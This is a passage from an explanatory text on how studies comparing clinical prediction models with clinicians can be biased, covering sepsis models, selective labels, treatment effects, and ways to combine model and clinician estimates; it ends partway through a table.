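Lactate builds up in the blood when the body's tissues are short of oxygen, so a doctor who orders an urgent lactate test is usually worried about the patient. The order enters the record before the laboratory has a result. Patients with worried doctors do worse on average, so a model trained on old records will give a higher risk to anyone with such an order, and its prediction will partly reflect the doctor's own worry. This is not a data error like a laboratory result filed under the wrong time, because the order was in the record when the model made its prediction.

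The timing of a test can predict a patient's outcome better than its result. Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues (2021), in *Machine learning for patient risk stratification*, give the example of white-cell counts. On average, patients with an abnormal count were more likely to be alive three years later than patients with a normal count from a test at an unusual hour. A test at such an hour suggests that a clinician was already worried about the patient.

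Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues used billing records to test how well a model could predict from this kind of information alone. A bill can show that a patient had two troponin tests (which look for heart damage), a chest X-ray and a dose of a diuretic, but not what the tests found. The researchers trained neural networks on 42.9 million admissions to 973 American hospitals, using the patient's demographic details, some facts about the admission, and the charges from the first day. The table compares the networks' AUROCs with the best published figures for models that used the full electronic record.

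| Outcome | Billing records | Full records |
|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Stay of seven days or more | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| Readmission within 30 days | 0.71 | 0.77 |

The billing models had no vital signs, laboratory results or notes. They also covered a shorter period. A patient who arrived at 11.30 p.m. contributed only half an hour of data to them, but 24 hours to the full-record models. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues conclude that a model should outperform the billing models before anyone claims that it can guide clinicians' decisions about individual patients.

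That is a sensible minimum, but the result doesn't show that full-record models merely copy clinicians. Going from 0.89 to 0.95 cuts the share of wrongly ordered pairs of patients from 11% to 5%, so test results and notes seem to add a good deal. The comparison is also loose, because the full-record models came from two hospitals with different patients. Much of the billing models' accuracy came from demographic and admission details, before the researchers added any charges, so the 0.89 reflects age and the circumstances of admission as well as doctors' suspicions.

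A model that relies on clinicians' orders can also be wrong in a predictable way. If a doctor suspects a dangerous condition and orders a test that comes back normal, the doctor stops worrying, but the model still gives the patient a high risk.

When a model's inputs reflect clinicians' decisions, comparing it with clinicians overstates its predictive ability, because it gets credit for their judgment. In the Mount Sinai study, for example, the inputs explicitly included the urgency level assigned by the triage nurse. The same thing can happen less visibly in any study that lets the model use orders placed after clinicians began to worry.

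### The Epic sepsis model before treatment began

One check is to evaluate a model using only the predictions it made before the first recorded sign that clinicians had recognized the disease. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) did this for a widely used model from Epic Systems, which sells electronic record software to many American hospitals. The study covered 77,582 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital, 3,766 of them with sepsis. The model recalculated its score every 20 minutes, and its inputs included antibiotics. The study took each patient's highest score up to a cutoff time, then repeated this with earlier cutoffs.

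| Predictions included | AUROC | Sensitivity | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only before the first order that suggested treatment for sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

An order for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, blood cultures (which look for bacteria in the blood) or a lactate test marked the start of treatment. In 85% of the sepsis cases, clinicians had placed at least one of these orders before the patient met the formal criteria. Before the first order, the model did no better than guessing.

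Some of the fall in the Epic model's AUROC has other causes. Earlier predictions have less data behind them, so Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographic details and past visits, with no orders. Its AUROC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. That drop of 0.09 is a rough estimate of the effect of predicting earlier, and the Epic model's drop was 0.15. The scoring method may also have contributed. A patient who never had sepsis or any of those orders had the whole stay to reach a high score, while a patient with sepsis often had only a few hours, which could explain an AUROC below 0.5. The evidence is still strong that the Epic model gave little warning ahead of the staff, but its AUROC of 0.47 isn't a pure measure of how much it relied on their suspicion.

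Epic released a new version of its sepsis model in 2022, which each hospital can tune on its own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 visits and admissions in four American health systems. Its AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 across the four systems, and from 0.80 to 0.90 using only predictions made before the first antibiotic, lactate or culture order. The new version therefore seems to find many patients with sepsis before staff place any of these orders.

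The new version was already sending alerts during the study, so an alert could have prompted the order that marked recognition. Wong and colleagues accept that this may have inflated its accuracy. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, avoided the problem by running the same version silently at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in the north-eastern United States. For the definition of sepsis on which they had trained it, the AUROC did not drop for predictions made before orders for blood cultures or intravenous antibiotics, but it fell from 0.89 to 0.75 for predictions made before the first lactate order. Average precision rose at the same time, which a loss of information would not explain, so the mix of patients probably changed as well. The silent test supports the main finding of Wong and colleagues,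 but it also shows that the result can depend a lot on which order researchers choose as the sign of recognition.

Lead time, the interval between a model's alert and the onset of illness, has a similar weakness. Researchers often set onset at the moment the patient meets a formal definition, but clinicians may act long before then. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians read descriptions of eight real cases and chose when they would start antibiotics. On average, they chose a time 7.0 hours before onset under Sepsis-3, a common research definition. In the silent test, the new Epic version's median lead time against the same definition was 3.4 hours. The two figures come from different patients, but they suggest that an alert can precede the defined onset and still come after a clinician would have started treatment.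 *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* found that Epic's first version had a median lead time of zero minutes in two county emergency departments.

### Tests for a claim of early recognition

Yang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut*, argue that the usual checks don't show whether a model can help before clinicians recognise a problem. A check for data leakage flags information that was not yet available at the time of prediction, so it misses an order that a worried doctor has just placed. Testing the model at another hospital doesn't resolve this if doctors there also order lactate tests when they are worried. Removing orders from the inputs is not enough, because the frequency of blood pressure measurements can also reflect a nurse's worry.

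One recommendation is that researchers decide in advance which recorded event will stand for clinical recognition, score the model only on predictions made before that event, and repeat the analysis with other plausible events. These events differ in how early they occur and how reliable they are.

| Recorded event | Examples | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A note of concern | "Suspected bile leak" in the ward-round notes | Staff may write it late or not at all |
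| An order for a test | Blood culture, lactate, scan | The order may be routine |
| A treatment | Antibiotics, transfer to intensive care | It usually comes well after the first suspicion |
| A formal diagnosis | Discharge code, complication grade | Staff may assign it days later |

A later event lets the model use more of the clinicians' own activity, which makes it look better. Even the earliest event is an imperfect marker of when clinicians became concerned, because a nurse may worry for an hour before anyone records it. This delay also favours the model.

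Developers sometimes make the stronger claim that a model recognised a change in a patient before the staff did. Yang and colleagues propose three tests for it:

1. **Can independent reviewers tell when the change became recognisable?** They read the record as it stood at successive times, without later entries or the model's output. Some of the records come from patients who never had a complication, so that reviewers cannot assume that something went wrong.
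2. **Does the model agree with the reviewers?** Researchers check its discrimination and calibration against the reviewers' judgements and count its false alerts.
3. **Did the model's alert come between the change and the staff's response?** Researchers compare the time of the first alert with the reviewers' times and with the recorded event that stands for recognition.

Suppose reviewers find no meaningful change in a patient's record at 2 a.m. but do find one at 4 a.m., and the doctor orders blood cultures at 7 a.m. An alert at 5 a.m. counts as recognising the change two hours before the doctor. An alert at 1 a.m. came before there was anything to recognise, so researchers have to judge it as a prediction, by how often such alerts come true. An alert at 3 a.m. may have come before or after the change became recognisable, since that happened at some point between 2 and 4.

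Yang and colleagues' proposal is careful, but they present it without data, and paying clinicians to reread records at many time points would be expensive. Most hospitals could more easily do the simpler part, rescoring the model on predictions made before each of two or three different signs that clinicians had recognized the illness. They could also compare the model with one that uses only orders and one that uses only vital signs.

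### A model that uses nurses' worry on purpose

Researchers at Columbia University and elsewhere developed CONCERN, an early warning system that predicts deterioration from how nurses chart. A nurse who is uneasy about a patient tends to take extra readings and write extra comments. CONCERN turns these patterns into an hourly score of green, yellow or red, which the whole care team can see. Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues (2024), in *Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System*, reported a 35.6% lower risk of death on units that displayed the score.

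Wan, Abdelrahman and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing prediction of inpatient deterioration by combining clinical and nurse concern features*, measured how much information the charting contains, using records of 63,285 intensive care patients from American hospitals. Those who died or had a cardiac arrest had an average of 38 recorded heart rates, against 25 for the others. A model that used only the number of observations of each kind had an AUROC of 0.67 for predicting death or cardiac arrest at least 12 hours ahead. A points score based on the vital signs themselves also reached 0.67, and a model with both kinds of information reached 0.71, so the counts contain information that the vital signs lack. The counts are not a pure measure of worry, though, because staff routinely take more readings from sicker patients.

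An algorithm's use of clinicians' suspicions is therefore a fault only when someone presents its predictions as independent of the clinicians. According to Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives*, Rossetti said that CONCERN would not work without nurses' decisions and expert opinions. A study of CONCERN against nurses on the same ward would therefore compare the nurses with a summary of their own behaviour. CONCERN is useful because it passes one nurse's worry to a doctor who has not yet heard it.

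### Treatment that changes the outcome

A prediction of severity is usually a prediction of what will happen under the care the patient goes on to receive. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), by Rich Caruana and colleagues, describes a well-known example from the 1990s, a project that used hospital records to predict which patients with pneumonia would die, so that low-risk patients could stay at home. One of the methods produced a rule that asthma lowered the risk of death. Pneumonia patients with asthma did have a lower death rate than the others, but this was because doctors usually sent them straight to intensive care and the treatment there was effective.

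A hospital that followed the rule would have sent some of its most vulnerable patients home. The project's most accurate model was a neural network, with an AUROC of 0.86 against 0.77 for logistic regression, but the team chose logistic regression because nobody could inspect the network for similar rules.

When a model learns the effect of treatment along with the effect of disease, any test on stored records favors the model. A doctor may rate a patient with asthma as high-risk, meaning that the patient will die without intensive care. If the patient receives intensive care and survives, the test marks the doctor wrong and the model right for predicting survival.

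Treatment also distorts comparisons at the bedside, because a correct warning can be counted as a false alarm if treatment prevents the predicted outcome. In an invented example, 40 patients will need intensive care unless someone intervenes early. Nurses are worried about 30 of them and a model also flags 30, so each identifies 75%. The team acts on the nurses' concerns and prevents half of those transfers. Nobody acts on the model's flags because nobody sees them.

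| Who flagged the patients | Would need intensive care without help | Help prevented it | Recorded as needing intensive care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurses and model | 24 | 12 | 12 |
| Nurses only | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Model only | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Neither | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| **Total** | **40** | **15** | **25** |

The record contains 25 transfers. The nurses had flagged 15 of those patients (60%) and the model 18 (72%), so the model looks clearly better, although the two were equally good. The 15 patients who avoided transfer because the nurses were worried all count as false alarms for the nurses, and 12 of them also count as false alarms for the model.

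The size of the distortion depends on how well the help works. If it prevented only one transfer in five, the recorded sensitivities would be 71% for the nurses and 74% for the model. If it always worked, the only recorded transfers would be the ten patients the nurses had missed, and the nurses' recorded sensitivity would be zero. Bedside studies of deterioration therefore favour the model whenever staff act on their own concerns and the action helps. In the Toronto study, for example, some of the clinicians' apparent false alarms may have been patients they helped in time.

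The bias is in the opposite direction when a pessimistic prediction leads to less treatment. A doctor who expects a patient to die may advise against intensive care, and the patient may then die for lack of it. This may partly explain why the Toronto clinicians predicted death better than the model did. If the team had already decided against intensive care for some patients, the doctors were partly predicting the result of their own decision.

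### Models that make their predictions come true

Once staff can see a model's predictions, the model can also change outcomes. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical hospital that offers radiotherapy to patients near the end of life. To avoid overtreatment, the hospital reserves radiotherapy for patients with the longest predicted survival. The model predicts shorter survival for patients with faster-growing tumours. But these tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital stops treating the patients it would have helped.

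The table adds invented numbers to this example, for 100 patients of each kind.

| | Fast-growing tumour: alive at six months | Slow-growing tumour: alive at six months | Model's AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before: everyone has radiotherapy | 40 | 70 | 0.65 |
| After: only those with slow-growing tumours have it | 20 | 70 | 0.75 |

Twenty more patients have died, but the model's AUROC has risen. A hospital that monitored only the AUROC would conclude that the model was working better.

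A good warning system produces the opposite pattern. Suppose staff start giving patients whom a model rates as high-risk an effective treatment that nobody received before. Fewer of these patients then deteriorate, so their outcomes look more like those of low-risk patients and the AUROC falls. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove both results for a simplified case, with one yes-or-no fact about each patient and a treatment that previously went to everyone or to no one. Real hospitals are more complicated, but the paper's simulations produced harmful models with better discrimination under ordinary assumptions about how well treatment works. A change in AUROC after a model goes live is therefore not enough to tell whether the model helps or harms patients.

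Calibration can show whether using a model changed outcomes. Van Amsterdam and colleagues show that if a model is well calibrated both before and after staff begin to use it for treatment decisions, it has not changed any outcomes and so was not useful for those decisions. In the radiotherapy example, the model gave patients with fast-growing tumours a 40% chance of surviving six months, but only 20% did. Survival was lower than predicted, so outcomes had become worse for these patients. With a useful warning system, fewer high-risk patients would deteriorate than the model predicted. Both interpretations assume that nothing else changed in the meantime, such as the mix of patients or another treatment.

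Besides hiding the model's output, researchers who compare clinicians with a model can take these steps:

- Record what staff did after each prediction, and report how many flagged patients had extra treatment.
- Recalculate the results under several assumptions about how many events that treatment prevented, as in the intensive care example.
- Tell the clinicians which risk to estimate. "How likely is this patient to need intensive care if you carry on as planned?" is a different question from "How likely is it if nobody does anything more?" A model trained on ordinary records answers something close to the first.

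### Outcomes that exist only for some patients

Selective labels are outcomes recorded only for patients whom clinicians chose to test or treat. In a hypothetical example, 100 emergency patients have identical records. Doctors test the 40 who look unwell for a blocked heart artery and find one in 12 of them. They send the other 60 home, 3 of whom have an undiscovered blockage. Researchers who later compare the doctors with a model must decide how to handle the 60 patients without test results.

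| What researchers do with the 60 | What the data then show | Whom it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 12 of 40 patients are ill. A model trained on tested patients gives everyone a 30% risk, which looks exactly right. | The model |
| Count them as healthy | 12 of 100 patients are ill, and the doctors missed none of them. | The clinicians |

If the researchers leave out the patients who went home, the doctors get no credit for separating a group with a 30% risk from one with a 5% risk, which was the hard part of the job. The model's estimate of 30% is also six times too high for those patients. If the researchers count them as healthy, the doctors' mistakes disappear from the data, and a model's correct flag for one of the three missed patients counts as a false alarm.

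Sepsis studies often identify cases from clinicians' orders. Under Sepsis-3, researchers recognise a suspected infection from an order for a culture together with antibiotics, so a patient whose infection nobody suspected is not counted as having sepsis. Wong and colleagues acknowledge this limit. At Michigan, where the definition of sepsis was broader, 228 of the 3,766 patients with sepsis (6%) had none of the four kinds of order that marked the start of treatment. Some of them may not have had an infection, but a warning would have been most useful for any who did.

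In *Diagnosing Physician Error* (2022), a study of how emergency doctors test for heart attack, Sendhil Mullainathan and Ziad Obermeyer found a way to learn something about untested patients. The tests were stress tests and cardiac catheterisation, in which a doctor threads a tube to the heart to look for blocked arteries. Mullainathan and Obermeyer counted a test as useful if it led to a stent or bypass surgery. They trained a model on tested patients to predict which tests would be useful, then applied it to other patients, tested and untested.

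Overtesting was easier to identify than undertesting, because every tested patient has a result. The study found that many tested patients had a low predicted risk, and few of their tests led to treatment. The doctors could not have had good information about these patients that the model lacked, since the tests came back negative about as often as the model predicted.

A high predicted risk does not by itself prove that a doctor was wrong to leave a patient untested, because the doctor may have noticed something reassuring that was not in the record, as with the 60 patients in the invented example. Mullainathan and Obermeyer therefore looked at how many of these untested, high-risk patients had a heart attack diagnosis or a cardiac arrest, or died, in the weeks after the visit. Hospitals record these outcomes whether or not a doctor orders a test. The rates were high enough to suggest that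 doctors had missed real cases.

But a high death rate doesn't show that testing would have saved anyone, since these patients might have been too frail for surgery. Mullainathan and Obermeyer therefore compared emergency shifts with more testing to shifts with less. Patients don't choose a shift by how much testing is done on it, so those who arrive on different shifts should be similar. Patients with a high predicted risk were less likely to die in the following year if they arrived on a shift with more testing, while extra testing made no visible difference for patients with a low predicted risk.

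The doctors were thus testing too many low-risk patients and too few high-risk ones. Mullainathan and Obermeyer attribute this partly to doctors giving too much weight to obvious signs such as chest pain. Their method deals with selective labels more convincingly than the others discussed here, because it does not assume that either the doctor or the model is right about untested patients. But it needs many patients, an outcome that hospitals record for everyone, and shifts or doctors that differ in how much they test.

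Comparisons of severity predictions have the same problem on a smaller scale. Chou's bilirubin study had outcomes only for babies whose doctors had ordered another blood test. The clinicians and the models made predictions for the same babies, so the difference in their performance is valid for that group. But the study could not measure how well the clinicians had identified babies who needed no further test, which slightly favours the models.

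Researchers can reduce the bias by choosing an outcome recorded for every patient, such as death within 30 days, taken from a national register, rather than death in hospital. If the outcome depends on a test, they should report how many patients went without it and calculate the results twice, once excluding untested patients and once counting them as healthy. If the test is safe and cheap, they can also perform it on a random sample of patients whom the clinicians would not have tested.

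### Outcomes that miss severity

Even an outcome that hospitals record for everyone can be a poor measure of illness. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), Obermeyer, Brian Powers and colleagues examined a commercial risk score that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care. The score was meant to find the patients with the greatest health needs, but its developers had trained it to predict the cost of care.

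The algorithm predicted cost equally well for Black and White patients, but at the same score, Black patients were sicker. Among patients with scores high enough for automatic referral to the programme, Black patients had about 26% more chronic illnesses than White patients. This was because health systems spent about $1,800 a year less on Black patients than on White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. If the programme had chosen patients by health rather than cost, the Black share of those referred would have risen from 18% to 47%. The researchers then worked with the developer on a score that predicted both health and cost, which removed most of the bias.

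A faulty proxy for severity usually gives the model an advantage over clinicians, because the model is trained to predict the proxy. If a nurse ranks patients by how ill they are and researchers score her ranking against cost of care, she will do worse than a model that predicts cost, even if her ranking of illness is exactly right. The exception is a proxy that the clinicians making the predictions control, such as admission or discharge, because they may know what they intend to do.

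The choice of proxy can affect results as much as the choice of model. Dutta and colleagues scored the same predictions, for the same patients, against three standard definitions of sepsis. The AUROC was 0.94 for the definition American hospitals use in quality reports, 0.89 for Sepsis-3, and 0.85 for one that public health officials use to track sepsis. The 0.09 spread is wider than several published gaps between clinicians and models, so the result of a study that reports only one definition may depend heavily on that choice.

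Transfer to intensive care is a particularly ambiguous measure of severity, because it can mean that the patient is very ill or that staff reacted in time. In the CONCERN trial, patients on the units that displayed the score were less likely to die but had a 24.9% higher risk of an unplanned transfer to intensive care. The extra transfers may well have helped prevent deaths. A researcher who used transfers to measure severity would conclude that the system had made patients worse, and one who combined deaths and transfers into a single outcome could easily find no effect, because transfers are usually more common.

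Researchers can test a proxy by comparing patients with the same predicted risk on another measure of illness, such as the number of chronic conditions, abnormal laboratory results or later deaths. They should compare patients by race, income, age and hospital, because the health system may treat these groups differently. If one group is consistently sicker at the same predicted risk, the proxy misses some of that group's severity. In that case, a model that predicts the proxy better than the staff do is not evidence that it is better at judging how ill those patients are.

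## Combining the model's estimate with the clinician's

A hospital that has both estimates can combine them instead of choosing the more accurate one. Combining them helps only if clinicians' estimates contain information the model lacks, and the combined estimate can include that information without too many of the clinicians' errors.

### Do clinicians know something the model doesn't?

Average error doesn't show whether a doctor's estimate can add anything to a model's. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which an outcome depends on one recorded fact and one unrecorded fact. The model uses the recorded fact exactly. A doctor sees both facts but registers only whether each is good or bad, and her judgement varies from day to day. The model can easily have the smaller error, even though the doctor has information the model lacks. A second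 doctor who ignores the unrecorded fact might do about as badly as the first, and their errors alone would not show which doctor's estimate could improve on the model's.

The test that Alur and colleagues propose looks at patients whom the model cannot tell apart. If two patients have identical inputs, any model that uses only those inputs must give them the same risk. A doctor who still tends to give the higher estimate to the patient who does worse must be using something else. The test works as follows:

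1. Pair up patients whose inputs are identical, or as close as possible.
2. Calculate the doctors' total error over all the pairs.
3. For each pair, toss a coin. If it lands heads, swap the doctors' estimates for the two patients. Then recalculate the total error.
4. Repeat the third step 1,000 times. If the doctors had no private information, the swaps would do no harm on average, and the real error would look like any of the others. If nearly every swapped version has a larger error, the doctors knew something about the individual patients.

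Alur and colleagues ran this test on 3,617 patients who came to the emergency departments of three American hospitals with bleeding in the stomach or bowel. The Glasgow-Blatchford score, a points table like NEWS2, helps doctors decide whether to admit these patients. It uses nine facts, including haemoglobin, blood pressure and whether the patient has fainted, and guidelines allow patients with 0 or 1 point to go home. The study treated each admission as a prediction of a bad outcome, meaning an urgent procedure to stop the bleeding, death within 30 days, or a return to hospital within 30 days of being sent home. About 42% of patients had a bad outcome.

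| Who decides | Admitted | Sensitivity | Specificity | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 86% | 99% | 24% | 55% |
| Score above 1 | 80% | 98% | 33% | 60% |
| Score above 7 | 40% | 73% | 84% | 79% |

The score did about as well as the doctors at the cautious threshold. At the higher one, it was right far more often but missed a quarter of the bad outcomes. A hospital might conclude from these figures that the doctors add nothing.

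The swap test gave a different result. Among 1,000 pairs of patients with identical inputs, there were 44 in which the doctors had admitted one patient and sent the other home, and only one of the two had a bad outcome. A swap changes the error only in these pairs. In 42 of the 44, the doctors had admitted the patient who had the bad outcome, compared with about 22 expected from guessing.

A model that uses only these nine inputs therefore can't reproduce everything the doctors knew, but one with more inputs might. For example, blood-thinning drugs make bleeding worse, but the score doesn't include them. A developer can add them if they are in the record, but if the patient only mentions them in conversation, the hospital needs the doctor to take them into account. Which information counts as private depends on the model's inputs, so finding some can be a reason to improve the model as well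 as to keep asking clinicians.

The result probably overstates how much the doctors knew, because admission can affect the outcome. An admitted patient can have an urgent procedure the same day, which counts as a bad outcome, whereas an identical patient sent home is counted only if they die or come back. Some patients at home will do neither, because some bleeds stop by themselves. Alur and colleagues point out that a gastroenterologist, not the emergency doctor, usually decides on the procedure, and that the study did count returns to hospital. These points reduce the problem but don't remove it.

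### From a test to a rule

Exact matching on many inputs leaves too few patients in each group to compare. Even with nine coarse inputs, 2,893 of the bleeding patients fell into 669 groups, most of them tiny, and with hundreds of inputs almost no two patients would match. In *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*, Alur, Laine and colleagues (2024) therefore grouped patients whom no simple decision tree could usefully separate, which produced seven groups. Among 724 patients held back for testing, the doctors' decisions were still associated with the outcome within these groups, most clearly in one of them.

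However, the gain in accuracy was small. Predicting each group's average risk gave a Brier score of 0.144, and adding the doctors' decisions lowered it to 0.136, a difference that could be due to chance. There can thus be good evidence that clinicians know something even when using that knowledge for every patient helps little. Part of the reason may be that the doctors answered yes or no, and a yes given for 86% of patients carries little information.

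It may be better to ask clinicians only about the patients for whom their judgment adds most. One of the rules Alur and colleagues tested automated the admission decision for six of the seven groups (86% of patients) and left the other group to doctors. It admitted 54% of the patients who turned out not to need admission, compared with 77% when doctors decided for everyone. But its sensitivity was 97.4%, below the guideline minimum of 99%. The researchers also compared 2,187 possible rules on the same 724 patients, so the best-looking ones probably did well partly by luck.

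Clinicians can also add information when they have the same data as the algorithm. *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (2024) applied the same method to chest X-rays. Radiologists were no more accurate than the algorithms on average, but they added information for a group of nearly 30% of patients whom the algorithms could not tell apart. The radiologists had only the X-ray, so they must have read the same image differently.

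### What averaging can gain

The simplest combination is the average. Suppose that a model and a clinician both predict a number, that neither is too high or too low on average, and that the model's errors have a spread (standard deviation) of 1.0 and the clinician's a spread of 1.3. The ratio is about the same as in the bilirubin study. The spread of the averaged estimate is

½ × √(m² + c² + 2 × r × m × c)

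where m and c are the two spreads and r is the correlation between the errors. If the errors correlate at 0.3, the result is ½ × √(1 + 1.69 + 0.78) = 0.93, so the average beats the model even though the clinician is clearly worse. If they correlate at 0.8, the result is ½ × √(1 + 1.69 + 2.08) = 1.09, and the hospital would do better with the model alone. The plain average wins only when the correlation is below about 0.50.

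The correlation between the model's errors and the clinician's matters because errors cancel only when they point in opposite directions, and errors in predicting severity often point the same way. The model and the clinician both rely on much of the same record, and neither can foresee a blood clot that develops overnight in a stable patient.

A weighted average does better, because it can rely more on the more accurate side. The best weight for the clinician is

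(m² − r × m × c) / (m² + c² − 2 × r × m × c)

and the model gets the rest.

| Correlation between errors | Spread of plain average | Best weight for clinician | Spread with best weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.82 | 37% | 0.79 |
| 0.3 | 0.93 | 32% | 0.90 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 25% | 0.95 |
| 0.8 | 1.09 | −7% | 1.00 |

The clinician's weight reaches zero at a correlation of 0.77, which is the model's spread divided by the clinician's. Above that correlation, the formula gives a negative weight, but using it has negligible benefit, so researchers can safely set the weight to zero.

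Chou did not report how strongly the clinicians' errors correlated with the network's. But the confidence interval for the difference in their performance became much narrower when the analysis paired the two predictions for each baby, which implies a strong correlation. A rough calculation from the intervals, assuming normally distributed errors, gives a correlation of about 0.8. If that is right, the clinicians' predictions could have added almost nothing to the network's.

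These formulas assume that neither the model nor the clinician is biased. Oncologists tend to overestimate survival, and a simple average would keep half of that error. Researchers should first use earlier patients to correct each one's average error. They should also test the weights on new patients, since weights fitted to a few dozen cases can easily predict worse than a simple average.

For a yes-or-no outcome, logistic regression can do the correcting and the weighting together:

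z = a + b × log-odds of the model's risk + d × log-odds of the clinician's risk

The log-odds of a risk p are ln(p / (1 − p)), and z converts to a probability as in the earlier example of sickness after surgery. With invented weights of a = 0, b = 0.7 and d = 0.4, a model's estimate of 20% becomes a combined estimate of 10% if the doctor estimates 5%, and 40% if the doctor estimates 80%.

When a model has too many inputs for matching, the same formula can test whether the clinician's estimate adds information. The estimate adds something if d is clearly above zero and the formula is more accurate than the model alone on new patients. This may not be private information, because the clinician may be making better use of a recorded fact that the model handles badly.

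### When clinicians see the score

Few hospitals combine the two estimates with a formula. Usually a doctor sees the model's score and decides how much weight to give it for each patient. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) reports good evidence that statistical combinations of independent human and AI judgements outperform either alone. The evidence on people who see an AI's output is much less encouraging.

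The main source is *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis of 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023 in medicine and many other fields. People with AI help did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the person or the AI alone by 0.23 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). The combination did 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI alone when the AI was the stronger of the two, and 0.46 better than the person alone when the person was stronger.

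The averaging example shows how this can happen. Suppose the clinician's and the model's errors correlate at 0.3, and she moves her estimate a fifth of the way towards the model's. The spread of her errors falls from 1.3 to 1.12, but the model's is 1.0. She has to move more than about 36% of the way to beat the model.

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest another reason: people who are good at a task are also good at judging when the AI is wrong. In one set of experiments, people classified 81% of bird photographs correctly and the AI 73%, and together they reached 90%. When the task was to spot fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. The baseline is also hard to beat because it is the better of two scores, and in a small experiment the better score is partly due to luck.

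Newer medical studies largely show the same pattern, though most concern diagnosis. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 140 studies published up to October 2025, found that most reported benefits for clinicians working with AI, usually on short-term measures of task performance. *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer* pooled 23 studies and found a sensitivity of 66% without AI and 79% with it, and a specificity of 82% without AI and 87% with it, but reported that the overall difference was not statistically significant. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, a randomised study from 2026, found no clear difference between assisted physicians and the AI alone. The interval for the odds ratio was 0.45 to 3.44, so the study could have missed a large difference in either direction.

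### Four studies of severity

In *When Performance is not Enough*, Roller, Budde and colleagues (2022) tested a model that predicts serious infection within 90 days in people with a kidney transplant. Eight physicians in Berlin estimated the risk for 120 patients, 38 of whom developed an infection. They worked from the patients' records, first without the model and then with a display of its score, its trend over time and the facts that had influenced it most. The AUROC was 0.72 for the model, 0.63 for the physicians alone and 0.62 for the physicians with the display. Junior physicians improved with the display (from 0.58 to 0.64) and senior ones got worse (from 0.68 to 0.61). With four physicians in each group, differences of this size could be chance, so they are weak evidence that the score helps beginners and distracts experts.

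In one psychiatric study, the model predicted remission of symptoms about as well as the clinicians did, and seeing its predictions did not improve theirs on average. In *Prognostic predictions in psychosis*, van Dee, Kia and colleagues (2025) gave 12 psychiatrists and 12 trainees written descriptions of people with a first episode of psychosis. Each participant estimated the chance of remission after ten weeks for 22 of the 66 patients, then saw the model's prediction and could revise the estimate. For remission of symptoms, the participants' average AUROC was 0.58 both before and after they saw the prediction, and the model's was 0.59. All three Brier scores were 0.28, worse than the 0.25 from predicting 50% for every patient.

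After seeing the model's estimates, the participants changed about a quarter of their predictions, about as often for the worse as for the better. Always averaging their estimates with the model's would have been at least as accurate as letting them decide when to follow the model. With averaging, 54% of predictions would have been right, against 52% for the participants and 50% for the model. For recovery of everyday functioning, averaging would have raised the participants' accuracy from 72% to 79%, the same as the model's.

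van Dee and colleagues also noticed that the model did better than the psychiatrists on cases that most of them got wrong, though the difference just missed statistical significance. This is weak evidence that the model helps with hard cases, because selecting cases that the psychiatrists got wrong favours the model.

The largest improvement comes from *The Impact of Machine Learning Mortality Risk Prediction on Clinician Prognostic Accuracy* (Parikh, Ferrell and colleagues, 2025), but the study's design made an improvement almost inevitable. Fifty-one American oncologists estimated how long each of three invented patients with advanced lung cancer would live, then saw a prediction described as an algorithm's and answered again. The share of accurate estimates rose from 55% to 76%. The researchers had written the predictions themselves, based on estimates from a published prognostic index,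 rather than using an algorithm. They counted an answer as accurate if it was within 33% of those same estimates, so any oncologist who repeated the prediction was counted as accurate.

The study is more useful as a measure of how far doctors follow advice and how the form of the advice affects them. The researchers varied the form at random. A range in months, such as "18 to 24 months", raised accuracy to 82%, though nearly one answer in five stayed outside the limits. A comparison with the doctor's other patients, such as "a poor prognosis", left accuracy at 57%, perhaps because it doesn't give doctors a number to move towards.

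After seeing the prediction, the oncologists also changed only about 1% of their recommendations on palliative care or on discussing the patient's wishes for future care. Guidelines recommended both for all three patients, and most of the oncologists had already chosen them, so there was little room for change.

The most favourable result for assisted clinicians comes from the intensive care study by López Alcaraz and colleagues, which compared a model with four clinicians on 20 cases. The clinicians predicted death in hospital, use of drugs to raise blood pressure, mechanical ventilation and kidney failure, first without the model's probabilities and then with them. Two language models, GPT 5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (both now outdated), did the same, but they received only the clinical data and not the heart tracings.

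| | Results | Above the model's curve | About level | Below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians alone | 16 | 2 | 5 | 9 |
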